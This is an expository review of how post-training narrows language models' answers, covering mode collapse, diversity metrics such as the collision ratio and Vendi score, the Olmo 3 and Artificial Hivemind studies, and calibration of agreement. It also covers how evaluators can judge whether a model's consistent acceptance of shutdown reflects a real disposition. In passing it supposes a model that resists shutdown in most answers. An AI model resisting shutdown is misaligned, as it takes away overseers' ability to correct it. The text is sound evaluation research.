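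Experiments by Sinha and colleagues show the effect in practice. In a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 routes led to one and 7 to the other. A standard reinforcement learning method found both early but eventually went to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for exploring. The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to propose three-dimensional block structures that fit a given view from above. After ordinary training with a KL penalty, the model's samples covered 32% of the valid structures. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared, the samples covered 90%.

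If the grid result carries over to language, a type of answer that a model can express in many ways would have a similar advantage to the destination with 35 routes. There may be many more ways to accept shutdown politely than to resist it coherently. If so, acceptance could become the model's most common answer without earning a higher reward than resistance.

### Raters' taste for the typical

So far the raters' preferences have been taken as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these preferences already lean toward typical text, because people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $\alpha$ measures how much raters favor text that a base model finds probable. The optimum then becomes

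$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

When several answers are equally useful, the exponent makes the base model's most likely answer even more likely. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, the exponent is 6, and a 60–40 split between two such answers in the base model becomes 92–8.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but the estimates are harder to apply to the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability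 of the whole answer. Some of the measured preference may also reflect real usefulness, since a typical answer may be clearer than an equally correct one.

The narrowing can also depend heavily on how the evaluator asks. Zhang and colleagues found that models asked repeatedly to name a US state kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers instead asked for several states with a probability for each, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities were close to the names' frequencies in a large body of pretraining text. A different prompt may therefore recover variety that is missing from repeated answers to the first.

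### Supervised fine-tuning and the answers it copies

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, not to maximize a reward, so in principle the model should end up about as varied as its examples. Many datasets have only one answer per prompt, and a model that fits such data perfectly would give that answer every time. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety partly to small, curated datasets, on which models overfit to the dominant patterns and neglect rarer ones.

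The source of the examples also matters. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both already post-trained, wrote the worked answers for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues found that this version lost more variety during supervised fine-tuning than a sister version whose examples came from a wider range of sources. They suspect this happened because the two teachers' answers were uniform. The comparison isn't clean, since the sister version started from the already narrowed model and its data also differed in format and content. But the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a student can pick up a stock reply that its teachers learned from their own raters, even if nobody ever judged the student's answers.

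Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias toward uniformity. Let $p$ be the target distribution the examples come from, $q$ the fine-tuned model's distribution, $C$ the collision probability and $b$ the model's average error across repeated training runs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\text{variance of } q \text{ across runs}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b$$

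The variance and the squared error can only make the model's answers less varied than its target, but the last term can be negative and outweigh them. Suppose 70% of the example answers are yes and 30% are no, which gives a collision probability of 0.58. A model that has learned too little and still answers yes half the time has a collision probability of 0.50, so its answers are too varied. If it answers yes 90% of the time, the collision probability is 0.82 and its answers are not varied enough.

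Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from target to model, so it must shrink to zero as the model learns the target. They fine-tuned four small chat models on human survey answers and on programs written by people. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave more uniform survey answers than the human respondents, while on the programming tasks some models were more uniform than people and others less. Training on more data moved the models toward the human level from either direction.

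This is consistent with the Olmo 3 result, because a model that faithfully learns from two teachers with the same habits will share those habits, and its diversity will still be perfectly calibrated by this measure. The finding does not extend to preference fine-tuning. Skobelev and colleagues note that the mechanisms there persist as the preference data grow, because the optimum itself is concentrated. More comparisons only help training find that optimum more accurately.

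### The 2022 episode

Confusion over which training stage causes the narrowing goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a late 2022 essay by janus that made the term "mode collapse" familiar in discussions of language models. The essay described OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time at temperature 1, often with more than 99% probability on the next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, whereas the older base model davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

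The essay's title originally included the words "due to RLHF". Its author, janus, removed them after learning from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF, and apologized for spreading the error. Dozens of people had discussed the model with janus over several months without challenging the assumption. OpenAI had said only that it trained the model on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method.

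The method was supervised fine-tuning on data that included highly rated model answers, which is closer to RLHF than it sounds. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate only high-reward answers gives it roughly the same kind of concentrated target as reinforcement learning. An evaluator therefore can't rule out homogenization just because a model never went through RLHF.

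The essay also contains an early version of the inference from consistent outputs to goals. When janus edited a reply partway through, the model often returned to the same closing sentence, that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. Returning to one end point after a disturbance is a classic sign of goal-directed behavior, and janus remarked that the collapsed model resembled a coherent goal-directed agent more than a base model did, but left the significance open. It seems very unlikely that the model had a goal concerning whether bugs are real.

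### How far a trained answer spreads

Post-training can homogenize answers to prompts beyond those used in training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each multiple-choice question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

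With all three methods, the models increasingly chose the trained side when the prompt didn't ask for either side. Under supervised fine-tuning, they did so on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The tendency carried over to work and family life, two areas left out of the training, and to answers in the models' own words. It appeared even in models that had originally favored the other side.

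These models had acquired a disposition in the sense used here, and an evaluator who saw them favor the same side on every topic would be right to report one. It is much less clear whether they had also acquired an aim. As training went on, they became worse at answering from the opposing side when told to. Dierking and colleagues checked whether the models were refusing or unable, and found that in most of the failures they could no longer reliably identify which option matched which side. A model that picks the individualist option because it aims to promote individual freedom should be able to tell which option that is. Extra training on identifying the options restored much of the models' ability to argue either side and left their default answers mostly unchanged.

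## Measuring how much diversity a model has lost

An evaluator can measure how far post-training has narrowed a model's answers to a question if there is something suitable to compare them with. The measurement has four steps.

1. Decide on the answer classes before reading any answers, and include a class for replies that don't address the question.
2. Draw independent samples, each in a fresh conversation, keeping the prompt and decoder settings the same.
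3. Estimate the collision probability, or the chance of a match between two answers.
4. Do the same for a reference, such as the base model, and compare the two figures.

Defining the classes before reading the samples prevents an evaluator from choosing them to raise or lower the agreement rate. For example, "Yes, as soon as this table has finished copying" could count as accepting shutdown or as stalling.

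### The collision ratio

If $p_i$ is the probability of answer class $i$, two independent answers both fall into it with probability $p_i^2$, so the collision probability is $C=\sum_i p_i^2$. With $n$ samples, of which $n_i$ fall into class $i$, the evaluator estimates it as the share of pairs that match:

$$\hat C=\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Summing the squared observed shares instead gives too high a figure, because it counts every sample as matching itself. For a model that splits 60–40 between two answers, the true value is 0.52, but the sum from ten samples averages 0.57.

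Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the reference's and call the result the collision ratio, $R$. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as the reference, and a higher one means that it is less varied. Suppose a base model accepts shutdown in 60% of its answers and resists in 40%, while the post-trained model accepts in 97% and resists in 3%. Then

$$R=\frac{0.97^2+0.03^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2}=\frac{0.942}{0.52}=1.81$$

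The inverse of the collision probability is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely classes that would produce the same rate of matches. In this example it falls from 1.92 to 1.06.

The ratio can't exceed the reference's effective number of answers, so 1.81 is close to total collapse here. If the reference had ten equally common answers, the same ratio would leave the model with more than five. The ratio can also be near 1 when the answers barely vary. If the base model already accepted shutdown 95% of the time, the ratio would be only 1.04, and the agreement would come mostly from pretraining. A model that resisted shutdown 97% of the time would also have a ratio of 1.81, so an evaluator needs to report the class shares alongside the ratio. An evaluator also can't tell from a high ratio why the answers converged, since a model that acquired a real goal of accepting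 shutdown during post-training would have a high ratio too.

Small samples make the estimate noisy. If a model splits 60–40 between two answers, ten samples give an estimated collision probability of 0.64 or more about 18% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, Skobelev and colleagues avoided this noise by reading the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed options. This works only when the evaluator can see those probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first. If it reasons first, its answer depends on which reasoning is sampled.

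### Choosing the reference

Skobelev and colleagues compared the diversity of models' answers with that of people's. Before fine-tuning, the three chat models whose survey answers were more uniform than people's had median human-to-model diversity ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, meaning they had roughly one-third to two-thirds of the human respondents' effective number of answers. All three had higher ratios on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, than on two American surveys. On programming problems, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. How homogenized a model looks therefore depends on the task and on the people it is compared with.

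For questions about a model's own shutdown, there is no obvious human population to sample. The base model is the natural reference, because any difference between it and the final model must come from post-training. But outside evaluators can usually get a base model only if its developer publishes the weights, and base models often don't answer the question.

Suppose the base model accepts shutdown in 45% of its continuations, resists in 30%, and writes a science-fiction scene instead of answering in the other 25%. If those scenes count as a third class, the base model's collision probability is 0.355 and the ratio is 2.65. If the evaluator leaves them out, the base model splits 60–40 again and the ratio is 1.81. The ratios differ because the post-trained model has learned to answer the question, which is not really a loss of diversity. It makes sense to report both ratios, along with the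 share of replies that didn't answer the question.

### Variety of words and variety of meaning

Answers to open-ended questions rarely match exactly and don't always fall into obvious classes. Skobelev and colleagues therefore score the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, so that the collision probability becomes the average similarity of two independent answers. For computer programs, they counted the edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. The result depends on what the score treats as similar, and scores based on wording can get the direction of a change in diversity wrong.

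Karouzos and colleagues found that two measures of diversity moved in opposite directions during Olmo 3's post-training. One counts the different words and short phrases in a set of answers, adjusted for length. On story-writing prompts, it rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final reasoning model. Over the same stages, a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the final model was telling similar stories in a wide range of words.

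Researchers usually measure meaning with an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Karouzos and colleagues define semantic diversity as 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers to a prompt.

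They also report the Vendi score, which turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. For $K$ answers, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by $K$. The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $K$ if no two have anything in common. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and count as 1.38 answers.

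### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues used these measures to test 13 checkpoints, or saved stages, of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. These included the base model and checkpoints from three lines of training that start from it. Think, which reasons before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly, both went through all three post-training stages. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, fiction and contested values. They removed Think's reasoning before comparing its answers.

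The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for both Think and Instruct. The score uses the same similarities, so it doesn't independently confirm the loss. Sampling temperature can't explain the losses, because all the models ran at 0.6, and moving the base model to that temperature from its recommended one cut its semantic diversity by only 11%.

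Most of the loss in both lines came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference fine-tuning. The Instruct figure for that stage is net, because Instruct started with Think's 62% loss and then recovered part of it. DPO then removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points, but there was little diversity left for it to remove from Think.

The measured loss of diversity depends on the reference model. An evaluator who compared the final Think model with its checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning would find no net loss, because the changes in the last two stages cancel out. Only a comparison with the base model shows that more than half the diversity was lost.

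RL-Zero kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity, but this may make reinforcement learning look less harmful to diversity than it is, because these models also learned less. They solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test on the first try, compared with 93% for Think. They may have kept some of their diversity only because training hadn't changed them much. The results also varied widely by task. RL-Zero kept 71% of the base model's diversity on one set of news summaries and slightly more than 100% on two programming tasks.

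Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing. They gave the Think models an empty block of reasoning, which forced the models to answer at once. On most tasks, the answers became no more varied, while accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry. The researchers conclude that training has built the narrowing into the model's weights, which seems right for most tasks.

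The paper's claim that suppressing the reasoning never restores variety is too strong. In its own results, suppressing the reasoning raised semantic diversity by more than 80% on all three summarizing tasks, and on summaries of Reddit posts diversity got most of the way back to the base model's level. The summaries also got worse. On one set of news articles, the share that a judge model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the recovered variety may just come from summaries that are bad in different ways. Turning off a model's reasoning is therefore not a dependable way to recover the answers it might have given before post-training.

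### Agreement because the mistakes are gone

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers will agree more often, even if it can still give every good answer it could before. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from a real loss of diversity. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured semantic diversity both across all the answers and across only the correct ones. A drop in diversity among the correct answers can't come from removing errors.

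| Task | Share of the fall that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Nearly all of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers on one programming task and good answers on the instruction-following task. The exact shares are less certain than they look. Dividing the published averages for the base model and the final Think model gives about 65% for MBPP, so the result depends heavily on the averaging method. The HumanEval figure is based on little evidence, because the base model solved only 14% of the problems even with 16 attempts at each, and its correct programs come from that small and probably easy subset.

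In a shutdown check, replies that miss the point are the closest equivalent to wrong answers. A base model may misread the record of the database job, or refuse to shut down because it is imitating a film villain. If post-training removes those replies, agreement rises even though the model hasn't lost any answer a competent assistant might give. The evaluator has no answer key for shutdown, but can have graders mark each reply as responsive or not, regardless of whether it accepts shutdown, and then calculate the collision ratio on the responsive ones. This won't catch a fluent answer based on a misunderstanding.

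When a model's good answers become less varied, extra samples also become less informative. Two of the models, RL-Zero trained on mathematics and Think with its reasoning suppressed, were each right on about 49% of algebra problems, but RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as varied as Think's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 percentage points and Think's by only 7. The two models differ in many other ways, but across the mathematics tasks, the more varied model gained more from repeated sampling at similar accuracy.

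### Similar phrasing, opposite answers

Some of the steepest losses were on PRISM, a collection of questions about contested values, where semantic diversity fell by 78% in both the Think and Instruct lines. By this measure, the two final models were equally homogenized. Karouzos and colleagues then scored the same answers using a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A score of 0 means that the answers imply one another, 1 means that implications and contradictions balance, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.

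The base model scored 1.09, Instruct 0.95 and Think 1.04. Think's phrasing had converged as much as Instruct's, but its answers still contradicted one another on balance. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think was expressing several defensible positions or was just inconsistent. The classifier was built for single sentences, so the researchers matched sentences by position, comparing the first sentence of one answer with the first of another, and so on. This is a crude way to compare answers hundreds of words long, so the difference between 0.95 and 1.04 is only weak evidence that Think's answers contradicted one another more than Instruct's did.

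Embedding models can miss differences in meaning, which is a serious problem when measuring agreement among answers about shutdown. "I would be comfortable with you switching me off now" and "I would not be comfortable with you switching me off now" share a topic, a tone and nearly every word, so an embedding model may well score them as close. An evaluator who relied on embeddings alone could report near-perfect agreement for a model whose answer reversed from one conversation to the next.

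### The Artificial Hivemind and its missing baseline

The best-known evidence of homogenization uses embedding similarity. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended questions to 25 language models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one question was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average, and some models produced identical phrases.

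The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In an announcement from the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), co-author Yulia Tsvetkov warned that the convergence could lead to "shared blind spots and correlated errors". Asking several companies' models the same question would therefore add little to a shutdown check if they have all picked up the same stock reply, since five yes answers would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

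Whether an average similarity of 0.8 is high depends on how similar truly different answers would be. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers to different, randomly chosen questions, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues object that any sensible answers to the same question would exceed this baseline just by staying on topic. An answer about a fictional religion will look different from one about oxygen levels, however original each is.

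They built a stricter baseline from answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. They used responses shared by the original researchers and sorted them by idea in two ways. For all 50 questions, an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings. For 15 of the questions, a language model read the text of 100 answers per question and assigned each to one core idea.

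| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same question, different ideas (labeled from the text) | 0.70 | 20% |

Between 20% and 32% of the pairs that express different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold. The similarity score is a mediocre guide to whether two answers share an idea. Given one pair that shares an idea and one that doesn't, it scores the first pair higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs aren't a matched baseline for answers to the same prompt.

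The stricter baseline also has weaknesses. Grouping answers by their embeddings and then measuring the similarity of those embeddings is partly circular, which is a reason to trust the labels from the text more. Both versions of the baseline also consist entirely of model answers. If all the models share a style that makes even their different ideas sound alike, the baseline includes that similarity and understates the homogenization.

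The Vendi scores for Olmo 3 aren't counts of ideas either. If 16 answers all had a similarity of 0.7 to one another, which is typical of different ideas in the reanalysis, their Vendi score would be only 3.9. The base model's 3.4 "effective answers" could therefore come from a set in which nearly every answer expressed a different idea, although the comparison is inexact because the two studies used different embedding models. The fall from 3.4 to 1.8 is better evidence of lost diversity than either score alone, because both scores come from the same prompts and the same embedding model.

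### What survives the reanalysis

The similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured seems to persist in newer models. In their study, 61% of pairs of answers to the same question had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate among pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the work by collecting metaphors from mostly newer models, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805.

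The metaphors about time are also heavily concentrated, although they don't form the two clusters that the original paper described. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers from their own 15 models and in 90.2% of the answers that the original researchers shared. Weaving, the supposed second cluster, appeared in only 3.3% of the shared answers. Among the 15 models' answers, 617 offered a single metaphor, and 85% of those used a river. That gives a collision probability of about 0.73, even though the models come from three companies. This figure is stronger evidence of convergence than the similarity scores because it is based on what the answers say and not on their embeddings.

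Time was also a favorable example for showing homogenization. When the researchers labeled a sample of answers on each of their twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. The same model family can give similar answers to one question and varied answers to another, so the diversity of its metaphors can't be used to estimate the diversity of its answers about shutdown.

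The finding that different models converge is harder to judge. If each model's answers were distinct from the others', the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. If the models were interchangeable, a random draw of 50 answers would include about 22 of the 25 models. The observed average of eight models lies between these, and nobody has worked out what the average would be for a group of independent writers.

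Nobody knows how varied people's answers to these questions would be, either. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts to find out, but dropped the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the paid participants' submissions.

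A human baseline doesn't help much unless it matches the model's task. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), Matthews and Hamilton collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The most frequent 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of the word occurrences they counted, depending on the model, compared with 25% for human poems. Some of this gap probably comes from differences between the collections. The human collection held only 1,442 published poems and had a different mix of forms and subjects. The top 1% of words also tends to make up a larger share of a larger collection, because a larger collection gathers more rare words. Matthews and Hamilton present the human figure as approximate.

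In their results, the models also differed in which words they overused, and a single similarity score for the whole collection would not have shown this. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, which fits the idea of a hivemind. But Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, and no other model used it in more than 2%.

For the database example, a matched baseline would use answers that differ only in whether they accept shutdown. The evaluator could write 20 acceptances and 20 refusals about the same half-finished job, similar in length and tone, and score every pair of one acceptance and one refusal. If those pairs average 0.75, an average of 0.8 among the model's own answers is weak evidence that they agree. When a question has clear answer classes, as this one does, it is safer to have graders sort the answers into those classes and calculate the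 collision probability from the result.

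## What happened where agreement could be checked against the truth

Factual questions have known answers, so researchers can test whether agreement among a model's samples is a good sign that the answer is right. For base models it usually is, at least when they answer directly. After post-training, a model's samples can agree on most questions and still be wrong about half the time.

One common way to score agreement is semantic entropy, which measures how much a set of answers varies in meaning. An evaluator samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

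$$-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, use the capital of Canada as an example. The answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto" form three groups and have an entropy of 1.5 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. "Ottawa", "Ottawa is the capital" and "It's Ottawa" form one group and have an entropy of zero.

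A model's agreement is calibrated if its most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where 70% of its samples give that answer, and the same holds at every other agreement rate. A calibrated model can be wrong often, as long as its samples also disagree often.

### Why a base model's agreement means something

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base and post-trained models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The models answered two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They responded in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after written reasoning. For each question, the researchers drew 50 samples at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and compared the agreement rate with whether the most common answer was right. They ran more than 650 such experiments.

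Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. The smallest were about as well calibrated as the largest, even though they got many more questions wrong. Calibration also differed little whether the models answered in a word or in a sentence.

This is surprising, because pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the loss, the penalty that pretraining tries to minimize, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on a large group of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its favorite answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% and scaling up the other answers to match would reduce the average loss by

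$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

per question. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, so a well-trained base model shouldn't have this kind of error left.

The improvement is easy only if the model can estimate, before writing its first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. It needs that estimate to determine which opening words to make less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to base models from the Qwen2.5 family to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. The researchers also proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. The claim that pretraining finds these improvements rests on the experiments and partial proofs.

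### What changes after post-training

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because their repeated samples agreed more often than they were correct. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained with DPO was much worse.

The training objectives could explain this pattern. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but reinforcement learning and DPO don't, and a reward for being right gives a model no reason to give answers in proportion to their odds of being right. Suppose that, across many questions, a model's favorite answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice is right the other 40%. If the model gives the two answers in those proportions, its agreement is calibrated and it is right 52% of the time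 (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always gives its favorite, it is right 60% of the time. Training on correctness therefore favors always giving the favorite, which raises that answer's share of the samples from 60% to 100% without the model learning anything new about the questions.

If the change of loss causes poor calibration, going back to the old loss should help. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3 models whose training had ended with reinforcement learning.

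*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same direction of change. The study gave six base models and their post-trained counterparts multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and measured the probability of each answer letter. Because each answer is a single letter, its probability is roughly the share of samples that would agree on it at temperature 1. Post-trained models in their usual chat format were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the base models, but their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 22 points, up from 6. Most of the increase came from the training, and the chat format added about 3 points.

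Written reasoning can reverse the error. When base models reasoned through mathematics problems, their most common answer was right more often than their agreement rate implied. On school-level problems it was almost always right, although it often won by only a small margin. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so pretraining can't easily calibrate its answers. Post-trained models that reasoned first had agreement rates below their accuracy on the school-level problems and above it on the harder ones. Without an answer key, an evaluator testing a reasoning model would not know whether its agreement rate was too high or too low.

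### When all ten answers fall into one group

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often a post-trained model's answers to a question all fall into a single cluster. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, mostly using Qwen3-14B. The result depends heavily on how one judges whether two answers are the same.

| Method of grouping answers | Questions tested | Share with one cluster |
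|---|---|---|
| Shared pairs of letters | 790 | 40% |
| Similar embeddings | 790 | 79% |
| Each answer implies the other | 200 | 6–9% |

Liu treats the 40% figure as conservative because the embedding method finds even more uniformity. But the test of mutual implication, commonly used for semantic entropy, finds far less. On the same 200 questions, letter pairs put all ten answers in one cluster 28.5% of the time. Liu objects that mutual implication is too strict for longer answers, since two answers can make the same point but add different details. The objection is fair, but embeddings have the opposite problem, because they score answers as similar when they differ on the point that matters. Two embedding models found single clusters on 78% and 92% of 50 questions, yet their cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated. Liu takes the two high rates as confirmation,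 but the near-zero correlation is at least as good a reason to doubt that both models were detecting the same thing. However, a strong correlation is hard to get when almost every question has a count of one.

The comparison between base and post-trained models is more reliable because it uses the same method for both. With letter pairs, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave a single cluster on 1.0% of 200 questions, and the post-trained version did so on 28.5%. The average number of clusters among ten answers fell from 9.3 to 3.6. But letter pairs mostly measure wording, so a base model that expressed one opinion in ten ways could get a count of ten. These figures show that the wording converged, but not how far the meaning did.

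Some of the uniformity came from cutting answers off at 40 tokens, as most of Liu's tests did. On a subset of 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the single-cluster rate from 32% to 8%. Raising the temperature had a proportionally smaller effect. With five samples on each of 50 questions, the rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5, so an evaluator who raises the temperature will recover only some of the variety in wording.

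The differences between training recipes were much larger. On the same 200 questions, the single-cluster rate was 5.5% for a post-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 1.0% for a post-trained Mistral-7B, and 0.5% for Tulu 3, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Whether a model went through preference fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of how uniform its answers will be.

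Liu blames DPO, partly because the rate in another line of Mistral models rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 4.0% after DPO. But the average number of clusters in that line fell by about 0.6 at each stage, so both contributed. In Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning.

### How much token probabilities add

Liu also tested how well different scores pick out wrong answers. The standard measure is how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing achieves 50%. On single-cluster questions, semantic entropy also achieves exactly 50%, which follows from its definition. If all ten answers are in one cluster, the entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have to find out by experiment how many questions end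 up with a single cluster and how often the unanimous answer is wrong.

As an alternative, Liu used token entropy, the average spread of the model's next-token probabilities as it writes one answer. On single-cluster questions, it ranked the wrong answer as more uncertain than a correct one 60.3% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. On the remaining questions it scored 58.7%, against 57.2% for semantic entropy. Token entropy was therefore about equally weak on both kinds of question, and its advantage on single-cluster questions comes almost entirely from semantic entropy dropping to chance there.

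Using token probabilities also worked unevenly across subjects, and did worse than guessing in half of TruthfulQA's categories. On school mathematics it reached 72%, but ranking answers by length reached 85%. Token probabilities might serve as a supplementary control in a repeated-sampling check, but they can't replace the variety that post-training removed.

### How often the unanimous answer is wrong

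*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often high agreement goes with a wrong answer. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants wrote their own prompts and collected 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. One of the two tests was GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each.

The table covers two comparisons on GPQA, with one set of questions in the first two rows and another in the last two. The likelihood ratio, calculated here from Ding's figures, is how many times as often a model reached 80% agreement when its most common answer was right as when it was wrong.

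| Model | Most common answer right | Agreement of 80% or more | Wrong despite that agreement | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ordinary prompt | 52% | 59% | 39% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason first | 58% | 59% | 28% | 1.9 |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed more often than the smaller model's, but its answers were no more accurate, so agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was right. If at least 40 of 50 samples agree, the estimated chance that GPT-4.1's answer is right rises only from 48% to 52%. High agreement was a more reliable sign of a correct answer when the smaller model was asked to reason first, so written reasoning doesn't always lead to the poor calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found.

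Repeating the test rarely exposed the errors. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried it, even though their prompts differed. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. A smaller check on Claude models found similar overconfidence in Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so agreement between two companies' models isn't independent confirmation.

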